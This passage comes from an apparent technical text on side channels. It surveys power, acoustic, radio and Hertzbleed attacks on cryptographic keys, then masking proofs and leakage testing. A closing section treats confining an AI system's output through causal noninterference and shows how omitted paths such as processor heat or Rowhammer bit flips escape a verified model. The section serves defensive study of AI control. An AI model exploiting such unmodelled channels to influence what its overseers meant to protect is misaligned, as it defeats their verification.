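Kocher and colleagues measured the size of the effect on a smart card, using 4,000 traces and a known key. Readings taken at the first table lookup had a standard deviation of 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 255. They averaged 116.9 when the last bit of *v* was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. (A 1 drew less current on this card, but the direction depends on the circuit.) The gap is about half the standard deviation, so one reading reveals little about the bit. But the random error in an average of *m* readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√*m*. With 4,000 traces, the error in the gap is about 0.3, far smaller than the gap of 5.

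The same reasoning gives a rule for correlations. If two quantities are unrelated, their measured correlation over N traces is still not exactly 0, but typically about 1/√N. The true correlation ρ of the correct guess has to exceed this by some factor *z*, so the attacker needs roughly

N ≈ (*z*/ρ)².

The number of traces an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the correlation. For the smart card, the magnitude of ρ is about 0.23, so an attacker would need roughly 450 traces at *z* = 5. If a designer adds enough noise to make the correlation ten times weaker, the attacker needs a hundred times as many traces, or 45,000. Kocher's result for random delays followed the same square law. Kocher and colleagues concluded in 1999 that shielding and noise can make an attack impractical but cannot stop an attacker with unlimited samples.

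Under this rule, predicting the whole byte also reduces the number of traces needed. In the model of Brier and colleagues, predicting *l* of the *m* bits in a word multiplies the correlation by √(*l*/*m*). An attacker who predicts one bit of eight gets a correlation 2.8 times weaker than one who predicts all eight, and so needs eight times as many traces.

Attackers can easily collect this many measurements. In one DES measurement from 1999, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes. This was several times less than the ordinary variation at that point, but the effect was clearly visible with 10,000 traces. By then Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products. For the 2011 paper, they attacked AES on an FPGA, a chip with a user-configurable circuit. Recording 65,536 encryptions and computing the complete key took 125 seconds.

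### Keys from radio and sound

An attacker needs physical access to a device to cut into its power line, but can record its electromagnetic field or sound from further away. The 1999 paper already noted that an ordinary AM radio picks up strong signals from many cryptographic devices.

In *Stealing Keys from PCs using a Radio*, Genkin, Pachmanov and colleagues (2015) recovered RSA and ElGamal keys from laptops running GnuPG, a widely used free encryption program. The attack took a few seconds with a USB radio receiver about half a metre away. Laptops seem harder to attack than smart cards because their processors carry out billions of operations per second and a cheap receiver can follow only slow changes. The attack therefore used specially constructed messages. Whenever the decryption program met certain bit patterns in the key, these messages made it compute with specially structured numbers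 for long enough to change the laptop's electromagnetic field noticeably. The signal occupied less than 100 kHz around a frequency below 2 MHz. The apparatus was small enough to hide in a pita bread, and a consumer radio also worked.

In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (2014), Genkin, Shamir and Tromer showed that even low-quality sound measurements can reveal a key. Kocher and colleagues had mentioned acoustic measurements as a possible side channel in 2011 but expected their quality to be low. The 2014 attack recovered complete 4,096-bit RSA keys within an hour from laptops running GnuPG. A mobile phone lying next to the computer could serve as the microphone, and a more sensitive microphone worked from 4 metres away.

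The acoustic attack on GnuPG tested one bit of a secret prime number at a time. That bit determined whether GnuPG repeatedly multiplied by a number with a long run of identical bits or by one that looked random. The laptop's voltage regulator sounded slightly different in the two cases. A microphone could not have picked out a single multiplication, but GnuPG repeated the same kind thousands of times, which made the difference detectable.

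None of these attacks refuted a proof. Confidence in DES and AES rests on decades of failed attempts to break them, and the 1999 paper notes that cryptanalysts can study an algorithm's mathematics separately from the device that runs it. For RSA with suitable padding, cryptographers have proved that breaking the encryption is as hard as a certain mathematical problem. Such a proof typically lets the adversary submit ciphertexts and see the decrypted results. This list of permitted queries corresponds to the observation function in a noninterference proof, and it does not include measurements of current, electromagnetic fields or sound. The proof covers only the encryption scheme, which is a set of mathematical functions. Noninterference for GnuPG running on a particular laptop would have been a different theorem, and GnuPG came with no proof of it.

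### Hertzbleed: from power to time

All these attacks need an instrument near the target, so many designers of servers and operating systems leave power out of their models. But some processors contain a power meter that software can read, and researchers had used it to recover keys. Operating systems can block access to that meter, and until 2022 this seemed to restrict power attacks to people with physical access. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2022) showed that on modern Intel and AMD processors an attacker can measure differences in power using only a clock, even across a network.

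The cause is that nearly all such processors continually adjust their own clock frequency to stay within a power limit. A processor can run faster if it draws more power, but beyond the limit it would overheat. Wang and colleagues ran two test programs on an Intel i7-9700, which has a limit of 65 watts. Both started at 4.5 GHz. The heavier program slowed down after about 8 seconds and then alternated between 3.9 and 4.0 GHz. The lighter one slowed down after 10 seconds, to between 4.0 and 4.1 GHz.

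They then kept the instructions the same and changed only the data. The processor repeatedly shifted the bits of a 64-bit number containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. In each case the frequency alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, but the processor spent more time at the lower frequency when the number had more ones. Further experiments separated three effects on power. Power rises with the number of 1 bits and, independently, with the number of bits that flip from one value to the next. On some models it also depends on the positions of the ones.

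In a later talk, Wang and colleagues located the leak with a standard formula for running time:

seconds = instructions × (cycles / instruction) × (seconds / cycle).

Constant-time rules are meant to keep secrets from affecting how many instructions run or how many cycles each one takes. Earlier timing attacks exploited variation in one or both of these. Hertzbleed exploits variation in the length of a cycle, which programmers had treated as constant.

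### Recovering a SIKE key over the network

The effect is hard to exploit because each change in frequency reflects the average power over millions of cycles, so a secret bit has to affect power consumption for a long time before the clock responds. Wang and colleagues found a way to make this happen in SIKE, an encryption scheme then under consideration in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. They attacked Cloudflare's and Microsoft's versions, whose developers had written them to run in constant time.

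At the security level attacked, a SIKE server's key is a 378-bit number, and decryption processes it one bit at a time. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can construct a ciphertext to test the next one. With this ciphertext, if the next bit differs from the one before it, a step of the calculation produces the pair (0, 0), which is not a valid point on the curve SIKE uses. Later formulas multiply by these zeros and produce (0, 0) again, so almost everything the server computes from then on is 0. If the two bits are equal, the calculation continues with ordinary numbers. The server executes the same instructions in both cases, but handling zeros uses less power, so the processor runs slightly faster.

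Against Cloudflare's library, the attacker sent 300 copies of the ciphertext at once and timed how long the server took to answer them all. The server took at most 660.2 milliseconds if the zeros had appeared and at least 662.5 if they had not, a difference of about a third of one percent. Individual timings varied by more than this, so the attacker repeated the measurement 400 times for each bit and took the median. Against Microsoft's library, the attacker had to send 1,000 copies at a time. Trying all 16,384 possibilities was a quicker way to find the last 14 bits.

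The attack recovered the full key from Cloudflare's library in 36 hours and from Microsoft's in 89. After one wrong bit, no later ciphertext produces the zeros, so the attacker can recognize the mistake from a long series of slow answers and go back to correct it. This happened once with Microsoft's library. Both machines were on the same local network, and Wang and colleagues had not tried to make the attack fast.

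SIKE had a proof of security against attackers who submit ciphertexts of their own design. The proof relies on a check at the end of decryption that rejects any improperly constructed ciphertext. Every ciphertext in the attack fails this check, but by then the server has already done the computation whose duration reveals the key. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have invalidated the proof. Castryck and Decru, among others, later found efficient ways to solve the mathematical problem underlying SIKE. This made SIKE insecure for a second, unrelated reason, but it did not make the proof wrong either, because the proof had assumed that the problem was hard.

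The same effect also works as a covert channel. On one machine, a sending program transmitted a 0 by computing with data that drew a lot of power and a 1 with data that drew little, and a receiving program without special privileges read the processor's frequency. The channel carried 30 bits per second with an error rate of 0.03%. As with Lampson's service, which signals by varying its load on the machine, the sender needs no permission to communicate.

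### Beyond SIKE

SIKE was obsolete by 2023, so it was unclear how much Hertzbleed still mattered. In *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (2023), Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues extended Hertzbleed to three other targets, with widely varying success.

The least practical case is ECDSA, a common signature scheme, in the carefully written library BearSSL. Each signature uses a secret one-time number, and an attacker who collects enough signatures whose numbers begin with several zeros can compute the signing key. To hide how many leading zeros there are, BearSSL performs the full calculation on them. Computing with zeros takes less power, so the technique that keeps the instructions constant creates the difference in frequency. Wang and colleagues could detect this difference across a network. They estimated that recovering a key would take more than 200 days and did not claim that this was practical.

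They had more success with Classic McEliece, another quantum-resistant encryption scheme, and recovered an encrypted message after 17.5 days of exchanges with a server on a local network. The setup was somewhat artificial. ECDSA and McEliece are so fast that a simple server would spend too little time computing to reach its power limit, so the researchers built one that accepts many requests over each connection. They did not claim that any deployed server works this way.

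The third attack recovers pixels from another site's page and doesn't involve cryptography. A web page may display another site's page inside a frame, but the browser prevents it from reading what the frame shows. In Google Chrome, the attacking page can still apply graphical filters to the frame. The filter takes the same time for every colour, but the power the graphics processor draws depends on the colour. Because the graphics processor shares a chip and a power budget with the main processor, this changes the main processor's clock speed, which a script can detect by timing. The attack recovered 1 to 3 pixels per second on about half a dozen Intel and AMD machines, which Wang and colleagues call completely practical. A model of the main processor alone would miss this path even if it included power.

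Intel has introduced a mode in which the number of cycles that certain instructions take does not depend on their operands. This mode does not control how long each cycle lasts, and in the ECDSA experiments the leak was the same whether the mode was on or off.

### The response and the dispute over severity

The researchers informed Intel, Cloudflare and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2021 and AMD in early 2022, and published in June 2022 after Intel asked for a long delay. According to their website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel reported that all its processors are affected, and AMD listed several of its desktop, mobile and server models. Neither company planned to change its processors' microcode (the built-in low-level software that manufacturers can update). Intel instead published guidance for programmers. Cloudflare and Microsoft changed their SIKE libraries to reject the special ciphertexts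 before decrypting them, which reduced their speed by 5% and 11% respectively. This stopped the demonstrated attack but did not remove the link between power and frequency.

Users can break that link on most machines by switching off frequency boost, the feature that lets a processor run above its base speed. In the experiments, this kept the frequency constant. The researchers did not recommend it as a general measure because it slows a computer significantly and does not always work. In concurrent work that Wang and colleagues cite, Liu and colleagues extracted AES keys through a processor's frequency after lowering its power limits far below normal, which requires administrator rights.

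Intel called the issue interesting research but did not believe the attack was practical outside a laboratory. The discoverers considered it a real threat to cryptographic software, but told ordinary users that they probably did not need to do anything. Some other cryptographers thought even this was too relaxed, and within a week of the announcement they urged users and operating system developers to switch off frequency boost immediately. They argued that the mechanism was not specific to SIKE, and that two decades of research had already shown how to extract secrets from power measurements of many other programs.

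The 2023 results support the prediction that the leak would turn up elsewhere. The danger to cryptographic keys is less clear, since the attack on ECDSA stayed out of reach and the one on McEliece needed a specially designed server and more than two weeks. But a slow demonstration only proves that an attack can be at least that fast. Wang and colleagues expected that careful optimisation would shorten their attack on SIKE. As of 2023 they knew of no systematic way to find the long, secret-dependent computations that an attacker needs, and without one nobody can say with much confidence which programs are safe.

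### The excluded variable

Constant-time programming is meant to control execution time, which a remote attacker can measure. It leaves out power consumption, on the assumption that a remote attacker cannot measure it. Hertzbleed showed that an attacker can detect differences in power consumption through execution time.

On a processor that adjusts its clock to its power consumption, a program's running time depends on the values it processes as well as on the leakage trace and the public input. Adding operands to the trace works for a few variable-time instructions but not in this case, because Wang and colleagues found this dependence for additions, subtractions, multiplications, logical operations and values loaded from memory. If the trace included all these operands, almost every program that uses a key would count as insecure unless masking or a similar technique randomised the values.

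Time protection on seL4 has a related gap, since neither flushing the caches nor padding the switch between domains restores the processor's power budget. The i7-9700 exceeded its power limit for several seconds before slowing down, and the data it was processing affected when it slowed. One domain's secrets could therefore influence how fast the next domain runs. Buckley and colleagues left power out of their theorem because of the access that measuring it usually requires. That is safe only if power also has no effect on anything the attacker can observe without such access, and on these processors it affects clock speed.

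## Masking: proofs that include physical leakage

A chip's power consumption depends on the values it handles, and shielding or noise only makes this dependence harder to measure. Masking instead changes the values by splitting each secret into random shares, so that no small set of the values the chip computes reveals the secret. Unlike most of the proofs described so far, proofs about masking begin with an assumption about what the hardware physically leaks.

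### Two shares

To mask a secret bit *x*, the chip generates a random bit *a* and computes *b* = *x* ⊕ *a*. It then works only with the shares *a* and *b*, whose exclusive or is *x*. The first share is random and independent of *x*. The second equals *a* if *x* is 0 and the opposite of *a* if *x* is 1, so it is 1 half the time in either case. An attacker therefore needs both shares to learn anything about *x*.

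The predictions used in differential power analysis fail on a masked chip because *a* is different in every run. The attacker has to combine measurements of both shares. Suppose one measurement lets them guess a share correctly 55% of the time. Their combined guess at *x* is right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Their advantage over a coin flip falls from 5 percentage points to 0.5. The square law for noisy measurements implies that they need about a hundred times as many traces, and a third share would multiply that number by a hundred again.

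Faust, Grosso and colleagues explain in *Composable Masking Schemes in the Presence of Physical Defaults* (2018) that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the resources the implementation needs grow roughly with its square. This holds only if each measurement depends on few shares, ideally one, and is noisy enough, because without noise the attacker could read the shares directly.

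### The probing model

Several early masking schemes came without proofs, and attackers broke some of them. In *Private Circuits*, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003) set out to define security and give constructions that provably meet the definition. They were particularly concerned about undiscovered side channels, and thought it prudent to assume that more would be found. A metal shield, for example, blocks radio signals but not other kinds of leak. They therefore wanted a defence whose designer has to predict only how much information leaks, not how it leaks.

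In the probing model, the attacker chooses any *t* wires of the circuit in each clock cycle and reads their exact values. The circuit is secure against *t* probes if the values on any *t* wires, taken together, are independent of the secret. This is noninterference for an observer whose observation function returns the values on the chosen wires. Because the shares are random, the definition compares the probabilities of the observations instead of the observations themselves.

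The usual proof constructs a simulator that reproduces the probability distribution of the probed values without knowing the secret, much as Knox's emulator imitates a device. *Formal Verification of Probing Security via Conditional Independence* (Kura and Takashima, 2026) proves that such a simulator exists exactly when the probed values are independent of the hidden input shares, given the shares that the simulator receives.

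Few attackers physically probe individual wires. An attacker who measures power gets a noisy total for the whole chip, and the model represents this attacker by the number of wires whose values they can statistically combine.

### An AND gate that keeps shares apart

The exclusive or of two masked bits is easy to compute, because the chip can combine the first shares with each other and the second shares with each other. An AND gate is harder. If *x* = *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂ and *y* = *b*₁ ⊕ *b*₂, then

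*xy* = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₂,

so every share of *x* has to meet every share of *y*. With two shares, the construction of Ishai and colleagues generates a new random bit *z* and computes

*z*′ = (*z* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂) ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁,
*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *z*,
*c*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ *z*′.

In *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ the two copies of *z* cancel and leave *xy*, so *c*₁ and *c*₂ are valid shares of the result. A single probe reveals nothing about *x* or *y*. Each product combines one share of *x* with one share of *y*, so it is 1 a quarter of the time whatever their values. Each of the remaining internal and output wires carries either *z* or an XOR that includes *z*, so it is 1 half the time.

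The brackets are essential because computing *z* ⊕ (*a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁) gives the same *z*′ but puts the bracketed sum on a wire without a mask. Substituting *a*₂ = *a*₁ ⊕ *x* and *b*₂ = *b*₁ ⊕ *y* reduces that sum to *a*₁*y* ⊕ *b*₁*x*.

| *x* | *y* | Value on the wire | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | *a*₁ | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | *b*₁ | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | *a*₁ ⊕ *b*₁ | 1/2 |

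Anyone who probes this wire and reads a 1 learns that *x* and *y* are not both 0. An optimising design tool could easily introduce the error by reordering the exclusive-or operations, since their order does not affect the result.

The theorem in *Private Circuits* uses 2*t* + 1 shares of each secret to protect against *t* probes, because a probe on a product such as *a*₁*b*₂ can force the simulator to use two share positions. A footnote describes a variation that needs only *t* + 1 shares.

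Secure gates can still form an insecure circuit. If the same two shares of *x* feed both inputs of the AND gate above, the wire for *a*₁*b*₂ carries *a*₁*a*₂. This is 1 only if both shares are 1, so an attacker who reads a 1 there learns that *x* is 0. Refreshing the shares with new randomness before reusing them prevents this. Coron and others showed in 2013 that a published scheme did not refresh its shares sufficiently. Verifiers now use a condition called strong noninterference, under which a simulator for a gate needs no more shares of each input than there are probes inside the gate, and probes on the gate's outputs require no additional shares. Gates with this property are much easier to combine safely.

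### Glitches

In the probing model, each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals arrive at a gate at slightly different times, so the gate's output may change several times before it settles. These temporary changes are called glitches. Suppose *z* is the last signal to reach the AND gate above, and its wire still carries a 0 from earlier. Until *z* arrives, the wire for *z*′ carries *a*₁*b*₂ ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁, the value the brackets were supposed to keep off every wire.

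In *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations* (2005), Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald had a chip made with one unmasked AES circuit and two masked ones to test whether this matters in practice. All three had helped design one of the masking schemes, which came with a proof that every intermediate result is independent of the plaintext.

They first attacked the values in the chip's registers, which change once per clock cycle. Then they attacked the logic gates that compute AES's table lookup. For these gates, they simulated the circuit with its real signal delays, counted how often its wires switched for each input, and used the counts to predict the current.

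| AES circuit | Traces needed, attack on registers | Traces needed, attack on logic gates |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 120,000 | 25,000 |
| Masked, scheme with the proof | failed with 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Masked, an earlier scheme | failed with 1,000,000 | 130,000 |

The masking worked as intended for the registers. Against the second attack, the scheme with the proof raised the number of traces needed by only a fifth. Mangard and colleagues confirmed that glitches were the cause by repeating the simulation of this circuit without signal delays, which removed the glitches. The number of switching wires then no longer depended on the secret input. The proof was correct for the algorithm, but the physical circuit computed intermediate values that the algorithm does not contain.

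The attack required a detailed description of the chip's wiring, which an attacker usually lacks. In *Pinpointing the Side-Channel Leakage of Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, Mangard and Schramm (2006) removed this requirement. They found that the masked lookup circuit switches noticeably less when its unmasked input is 0. Using this fact alone to make predictions, they identified the correct key hypothesis with about 30,000 traces, compared with 15,000 for the detailed model.

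They also tried the attack that theory predicts will work when a chip handles two shares at the same moment. If the chip's current reflects the sum of two one-bit shares, the sum is 0 or 2 when *x* is 0 and always 1 when *x* is 1. The average is 1 in both cases, but the spread differs, and squaring the measurements makes the difference visible. On this chip, the squaring attack failed even with a million traces. The leak the proof omitted was therefore far easier to exploit than the one the designers had accepted.

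Mangard and Schramm traced the leak to the exclusive-or gates in the masked multiplication. Such a gate normally switches its output whenever one of its inputs switches. If two inputs switch at almost the same time, the output doesn't change, and the gate draws less current. The unmasked values affect when the inputs switch, and therefore how many output switches are missing. The amount of leakage depends on gate placement and wire length, but every version they tried leaked.

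Predicting even the amount of information that leaks requires knowing how circuits behave, because a glitch can make one wire leak information that would take several probes to obtain in the model. Ishai and colleagues had hoped that a designer would need to predict only that amount.

### Overwritten registers

Software has a similar problem when a program overwrites a register, because the current depends on how many bits flip. If the program loads the second share into the register that held the first, the bits that flip are those set in *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂, which equals *x*, so the current leaks information about *x*. The program never computes *a*₁ ⊕ *a*₂, so a proof about its intermediate values does not cover this leak.

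Balasch, Gierlichs and colleagues (2014), in *On the Cost of Lazy Engineering for Masked Software Implementations*, worked out how much protection remains if a programmer ignores leakage from transitions. Each transition is a function of two values, so an attacker who observes *k* transitions learns no more than one who reads 2*k* values. A program that is secure against *d* probes on values is therefore secure against at least *d*/2 probes on transitions, rounded down. With two shares, *d* is 1 and the guarantee disappears, while with three shares, *d* is 2 and the program remains secure against one transition probe. For shares combined by exclusive or, this bound cannot be improved.

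They tested the result on two microcontrollers with a masked version of part of AES. On the first, an Atmel AVR, the version with two shares leaked clearly within 1,000 traces, while the version with three showed no leak of the simplest kind in 10,000. The same happened on the second microcontroller, though the leak with two shares took more traces to see. The additional share nearly doubled the running time of the hand-written AVR program, from 627 to 1,168 clock cycles, but it spares the programmer from checking every register by hand.

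### Extended probes

To repair the model for hardware, researchers gave the attacker stronger probes. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on circuits generated from higher-level code, explains the rule for glitches. A probe on a wire reveals every signal that feeds into it, back to the last registers or the circuit's inputs. Registers stop glitches because they pass on a new value only once per clock cycle. The rule covers every order in which signals could arrive, so it soundly overapproximates glitches. For overwritten values, a probe reveals two consecutive values of the same wire. Faust and colleagues combined such effects in the robust probing model.

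Under the rule for glitches, the two-share AND gate fails immediately. A probe on *z*′ reveals *a*₁, *a*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and so both secrets. Faust and colleagues rearranged the calculation and spread it over two clock cycles. With two shares, the circuit first computes

*u*₁ = *z* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₂ and *u*₂ = *z* ⊕ *a*₂*b*₁

and stores both in registers. In the next cycle it computes *c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ *u*₁ and *c*₂ = *a*₂*b*₂ ⊕ *u*₂. A probe on *u*₁ now reveals *z*, *a*₁ and *b*₂, which include only one share of each secret. A probe on *c*₁ reveals *a*₁, *b*₁ and *u*₁, and the unknown *z* hides the share *b*₂ inside *u*₁. The price is an additional clock cycle and the registers.

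Engineers had already designed hardware schemes that resist glitches by never giving any block of logic all the shares of a secret. *Glitch-Resistant Masking Revisited* points out that several popular ones had no formal proof for arbitrary numbers of probes. According to Faust and colleagues, later work found flaws in such schemes as the number of shares increases. That work also showed that a scheme can resist glitches and satisfy the rules for combining gates when each is considered separately, but still fail when both matter at once.

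The extended model is still a list of known effects. Faust and colleagues mention another, coupling, in which neighbouring wires influence each other electrically. By 2018, nobody had fully demonstrated an attack that exploited it.

### From noisy measurements to probes

An attacker with an oscilloscope gets a little information about every value in the circuit. The noisy leakage model describes this attacker more realistically than a limit on the number of probes does. Prouff and Rivain used the model in 2013 to prove a complete masking scheme secure, but their proof assumed that some gates do not leak and that the attacker sees only encryptions of random messages. In *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014), Duc, Dziembowski and Faust removed both assumptions by reducing noisy leakage to probing.

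Their reduction uses an intermediate attacker who sees each wire's exact value with probability ε and otherwise sees nothing. An attacker who sees a bit with probability 0.1 and otherwise flips a coin can exactly imitate the measurement that identifies the bit correctly 55% of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. So an attacker who occasionally sees exact values can do anything that an attacker with noisy measurements can. If ε is small enough, the number of wires revealed in any part of the circuit will almost never exceed the number the probing proof allows.

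Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients*, give the smallest ε that works for any measurement:

ε = 1 − Σ_*y* min_*x* P(*y*|*x*),

where P(*y*|*x*) is the probability of measuring *y* when the wire carries *x*. In the example, each of the two results has a probability of at least 0.45 whatever the bit is, so ε = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The noise requirement becomes stricter as the number of shares grows, because each share takes part in more multiplications, which gives the attacker more opportunities to measure it. Faust and colleagues cite attacks that exploit this repetition. Ishai and colleagues had already shown in 2003 that their construction with *k* shares stays secure, except with negligible probability, when each wire leaks with a probability of about 1/(10*k*). For ten shares this is 1/100, so a measurement of a single bit may be right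 at most 50.5% of the time, which is much less accurate than the measurement in the example.

The 2014 reduction also loses precision as the number of values a wire can carry increases, according to *Unifying Leakage Models on a Rényi Day*. A byte can take 256 values. Béguinot and colleagues later found gaps in several proofs about noisy leakage, including the proof of a lemma by Prouff and Rivain. They patched or bypassed these gaps, and note that a flawed proof does not make its theorem false. They also corrected minor errors in a lemma by Duc and colleagues, which let them improve the bounds that rely on it.

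Even a perfect reduction leaves two physical assumptions. First, the noise of the particular chip must be measured, and it must stay at that level when an attacker uses better equipment. Second, the leakage must come from the wires or groups of wires that the model lists. If a glitch combines two shares into one signal, adding up the noise bounds for the separate shares does not bound the leakage from that signal.

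### Checking circuits

A program can check a small masked circuit by going through every set of up to *t* wires, working out what extended probes on them would reveal, and testing whether the result depends on a secret. The number of sets grows quickly, and a circuit with 10,000 wires has about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. Tools therefore use algebraic shortcuts, or check individual gates and then the rules for combining them.

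*Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware* (2026) surveys the available tools. REBECCA was the first to check a circuit's list of gates and wires directly while accounting for glitches. Coco-Alma also covers transitions between clock cycles, and MATCHI checks whether gates are combined safely. Chips for ML-KEM and similar quantum-resistant schemes need arithmetic masking, in which the shares add up to the secret. When the survey appeared in April 2026, nobody had applied the tools that follow a circuit over several cycles to large arithmetically masked accelerators for these schemes.

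Extended probes can also raise false alarms, since they include glitches that a particular circuit cannot produce. *aLEAKator* (2025), which presents a tool for masked hardware and software, uses a relaxed model that leaves out glitches on signals known to be stable. This avoids some false alarms, but the guarantee depends on identifying the stable signals correctly.

Other researchers verify the algorithm before anyone builds a circuit. Kura and Takashima point out that people have found several mistakes in handwritten masking proofs. They express probing security in Lilac, a logic for reasoning about independent random variables, and use its rules to verify three components. One is central to the security proof of Raccoon, a signature scheme unrelated to the TLS attack of the same name. Their proofs concern values in a program, so glitches and overwritten registers need a separate check.

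### Testing a finished device

Once a chip exists, its developers can measure it. Trying every known attack takes a long time, and a chip that survives may still fall to a new one. Balasch and colleagues instead used a test that looks for any dependence on the data. It records one set of power traces with the same input every time and another with random inputs, alternating between them so that gradual changes in the surroundings affect both equally. The masks are random in both sets. At each moment of the trace, it then computes

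t = (μ_F − μ_R) / √(σ_F²/*n*_F + σ_R²/*n*_R),

where μ is the average current, σ² the variance and *n* the number of traces, for the fixed (F) and random (R) inputs. If the masking works, the averages should differ only by chance.

The usual threshold for a t-value is ±4.5. With many traces, a single t-value exceeds it by chance only about 0.001% of the time, but a trace may contain millions of samples, and each one can produce a false alarm. Balasch and colleagues checked this by comparing random inputs with other random inputs, using traces of 5 million samples. The largest t-value in 200 repetitions was 5.6. They chose a threshold of 5, which t-values could still occasionally exceed by chance.

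A device that fails a leakage test leaks something, but the leak may be useless to an attacker. In an experiment by Balasch and colleagues, a masked C program with three shares failed because the compiler had turned a logical "and" into a branch, which made the running time vary with the data. The program passed after they removed the branch, but they did not know whether anyone could have exploited the variation.

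Passing the t-test depends on the number of traces. With *N* traces split equally between the two sets, a difference of δ standard deviations gives a t-value of about δ√*N*/2. After 10,000 traces, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations gives a t-value of about 5. A difference of 0.02 gives about 1 and would normally go unnoticed, though it would reach about 5 after 250,000 traces. As in the measurements of seL4's timing channels, a result below the threshold does not rule out a weaker leak.

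The test also compares only averages at single moments. Two shares whose sum is 0 or 2 with equal probability for one secret and always 1 for the other would pass, because the average is 1 in both cases, although the spread reveals the secret. Balasch and colleagues found this kind of leak in their three-share programs when they combined measurements from two moments. They had expected it, since the three shares were meant to protect only against the simpler attack. A pass therefore supports a claim only about the device, kind of statistic, number of traces and instrument used in the test. A probe held over a corner of the same chip would record a different quantity, so the developers would have to run the test again.

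## From keeping secrets to confining an AI output's influence

Masking keeps a secret from someone who measures a chip. Confining an AI system requires noninterference in the other direction, to protect integrity. The untrusted source is the AI system's output, and the protected variable can be anything in the world, such as an incubator's temperature.

### The property to be proved

Call the AI system's output A, the content of the permitted channel C, and the protected variables Z. If the AI system schedules computing jobs for a laboratory, A is the schedule and C is what the laboratory receives from it, namely the results and their delivery times. Z is whatever else in the laboratory should not depend on the schedule. The output is confined if

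P(Z | do(A = *a*, C = *c*)) = P(Z | do(A = *a′*, C = *c*))

for all outputs *a* and *a′* and every *c*. In words, if the permitted channel carries the same content, the choice of output makes no difference to the probabilities of what happens to Z.

The notation do(…) comes from causal inference and means that somebody sets a variable to a value instead of observing it. Suppose the AI system chooses light schedules on hot days, when incubators also fail more often. In the laboratory's records, light schedules are then correlated with failures, although they don't cause them. If somebody set the schedule regardless of the weather, the correlation would disappear.

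The equation is the familiar comparison of two runs, except that A replaces the secret, C replaces the public input, and Z replaces the observer's record. As with masking, it compares probabilities because the outcome is partly random.

The property places no limit on influence through C. If C is free text that a person reads, the property allows anything the person does because of the text, so it is much stronger when the channel is narrow. It is one possible safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the form of the specification open, and one could instead permit some influence on Z and bound the probability of harm.

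Suppose the world model contains only these three variables, and A can affect Z only through C. Holding C constant then blocks the only path, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it. Now add an omitted variable U, which A affects and which affects Z. If C does not affect U, and no further variable affects both U and Z, then

P(Z = *z* | do(A = *a*, C = *c*)) = Σ_*u* P(U = *u* | do(A = *a*)) P(Z = *z* | do(C = *c*, U = *u*)).

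Coincidences aside, the right-hand side is the same for every *a* only if the output does not change U, or if the changes it can cause in U do not affect Z. If neither condition holds, the larger model lacks the property, even though the proof about the smaller model is still correct.

Past records may not reveal the problem. Suppose a process shuts down in 0.1% of runs when U is normal and in 50% when U is high, and ordinary outputs make U high once in 1,000 runs. The overall shutdown rate is then about 0.15%. A model that omits U and gives every output a 0.15% shutdown risk matches the records well, but an output that always makes U high has a 50% risk.

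### Heat from a verified schedule

Suppose the laboratory's computer is bolted to the same 10 kg aluminium housing as an incubator, whose controller shuts the incubator down if the housing gets more than 1.5 K warmer than usual. The computer's two processors both take ten minutes to run a certain job, but one draws 30 W more than the other. The world model includes the jobs, their results, their running times and the commands sent to the incubator, but not power or temperature.

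Two schedules differ only in which processor runs the job. In the model they are equivalent, since the laboratory gets the same results at the same time and the incubator gets the same commands. The verifier therefore approves both. But the hungrier processor uses an additional 30 W × 600 s = 18,000 J, and nearly all of it turns into heat. Aluminium needs about 900 J to warm one kilogram by one kelvin, so if no heat escapes, the housing warms by

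18,000 J / (10 kg × 900 J/(kg·K)) = 2 K,

and the incubator shuts down. Some heat does escape in practice. If the housing lost 5 W for each kelvin of additional warmth, it would still be 1.7 K warmer after ten minutes, which is enough.

The omitted variable U is the temperature of the housing. The proof is correct, as it was in the case of Ben's wristwatch.

### Rowhammer

Computer memory provides a real example of such a path. The main memory of most computers, DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The cells lie in rows, and to read a cell, the chip raises the voltage on a wire along its row. Because the charge leaks away, the chip restores every row at least once every 64 milliseconds.

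In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed that repeatedly switching a row's wire on and off makes some cells in nearby rows lose charge faster. If a cell loses too much charge before the chip restores it, its bit flips. This effect, known as Rowhammer, occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses were enough to flip a bit. A chip can open the same row about once every 50 nanoseconds, so this many accesses take about 7 of the 64 milliseconds between restorations. Up to one cell in 1,700 was vulnerable.

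The flips are caused by a short loop that reads two addresses in turn and removes both from the cache each time, so every read goes to the memory chip. The addresses lie in different rows of the same bank, a block of memory that can keep only one row open at a time, so each read closes one row and opens the other. A version that read only one address left its row open and flipped no bits. The loop needs no special privileges and never writes to memory.

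The table shows how many bits flipped in one 2 GB module when it initially held only zeros or only ones.

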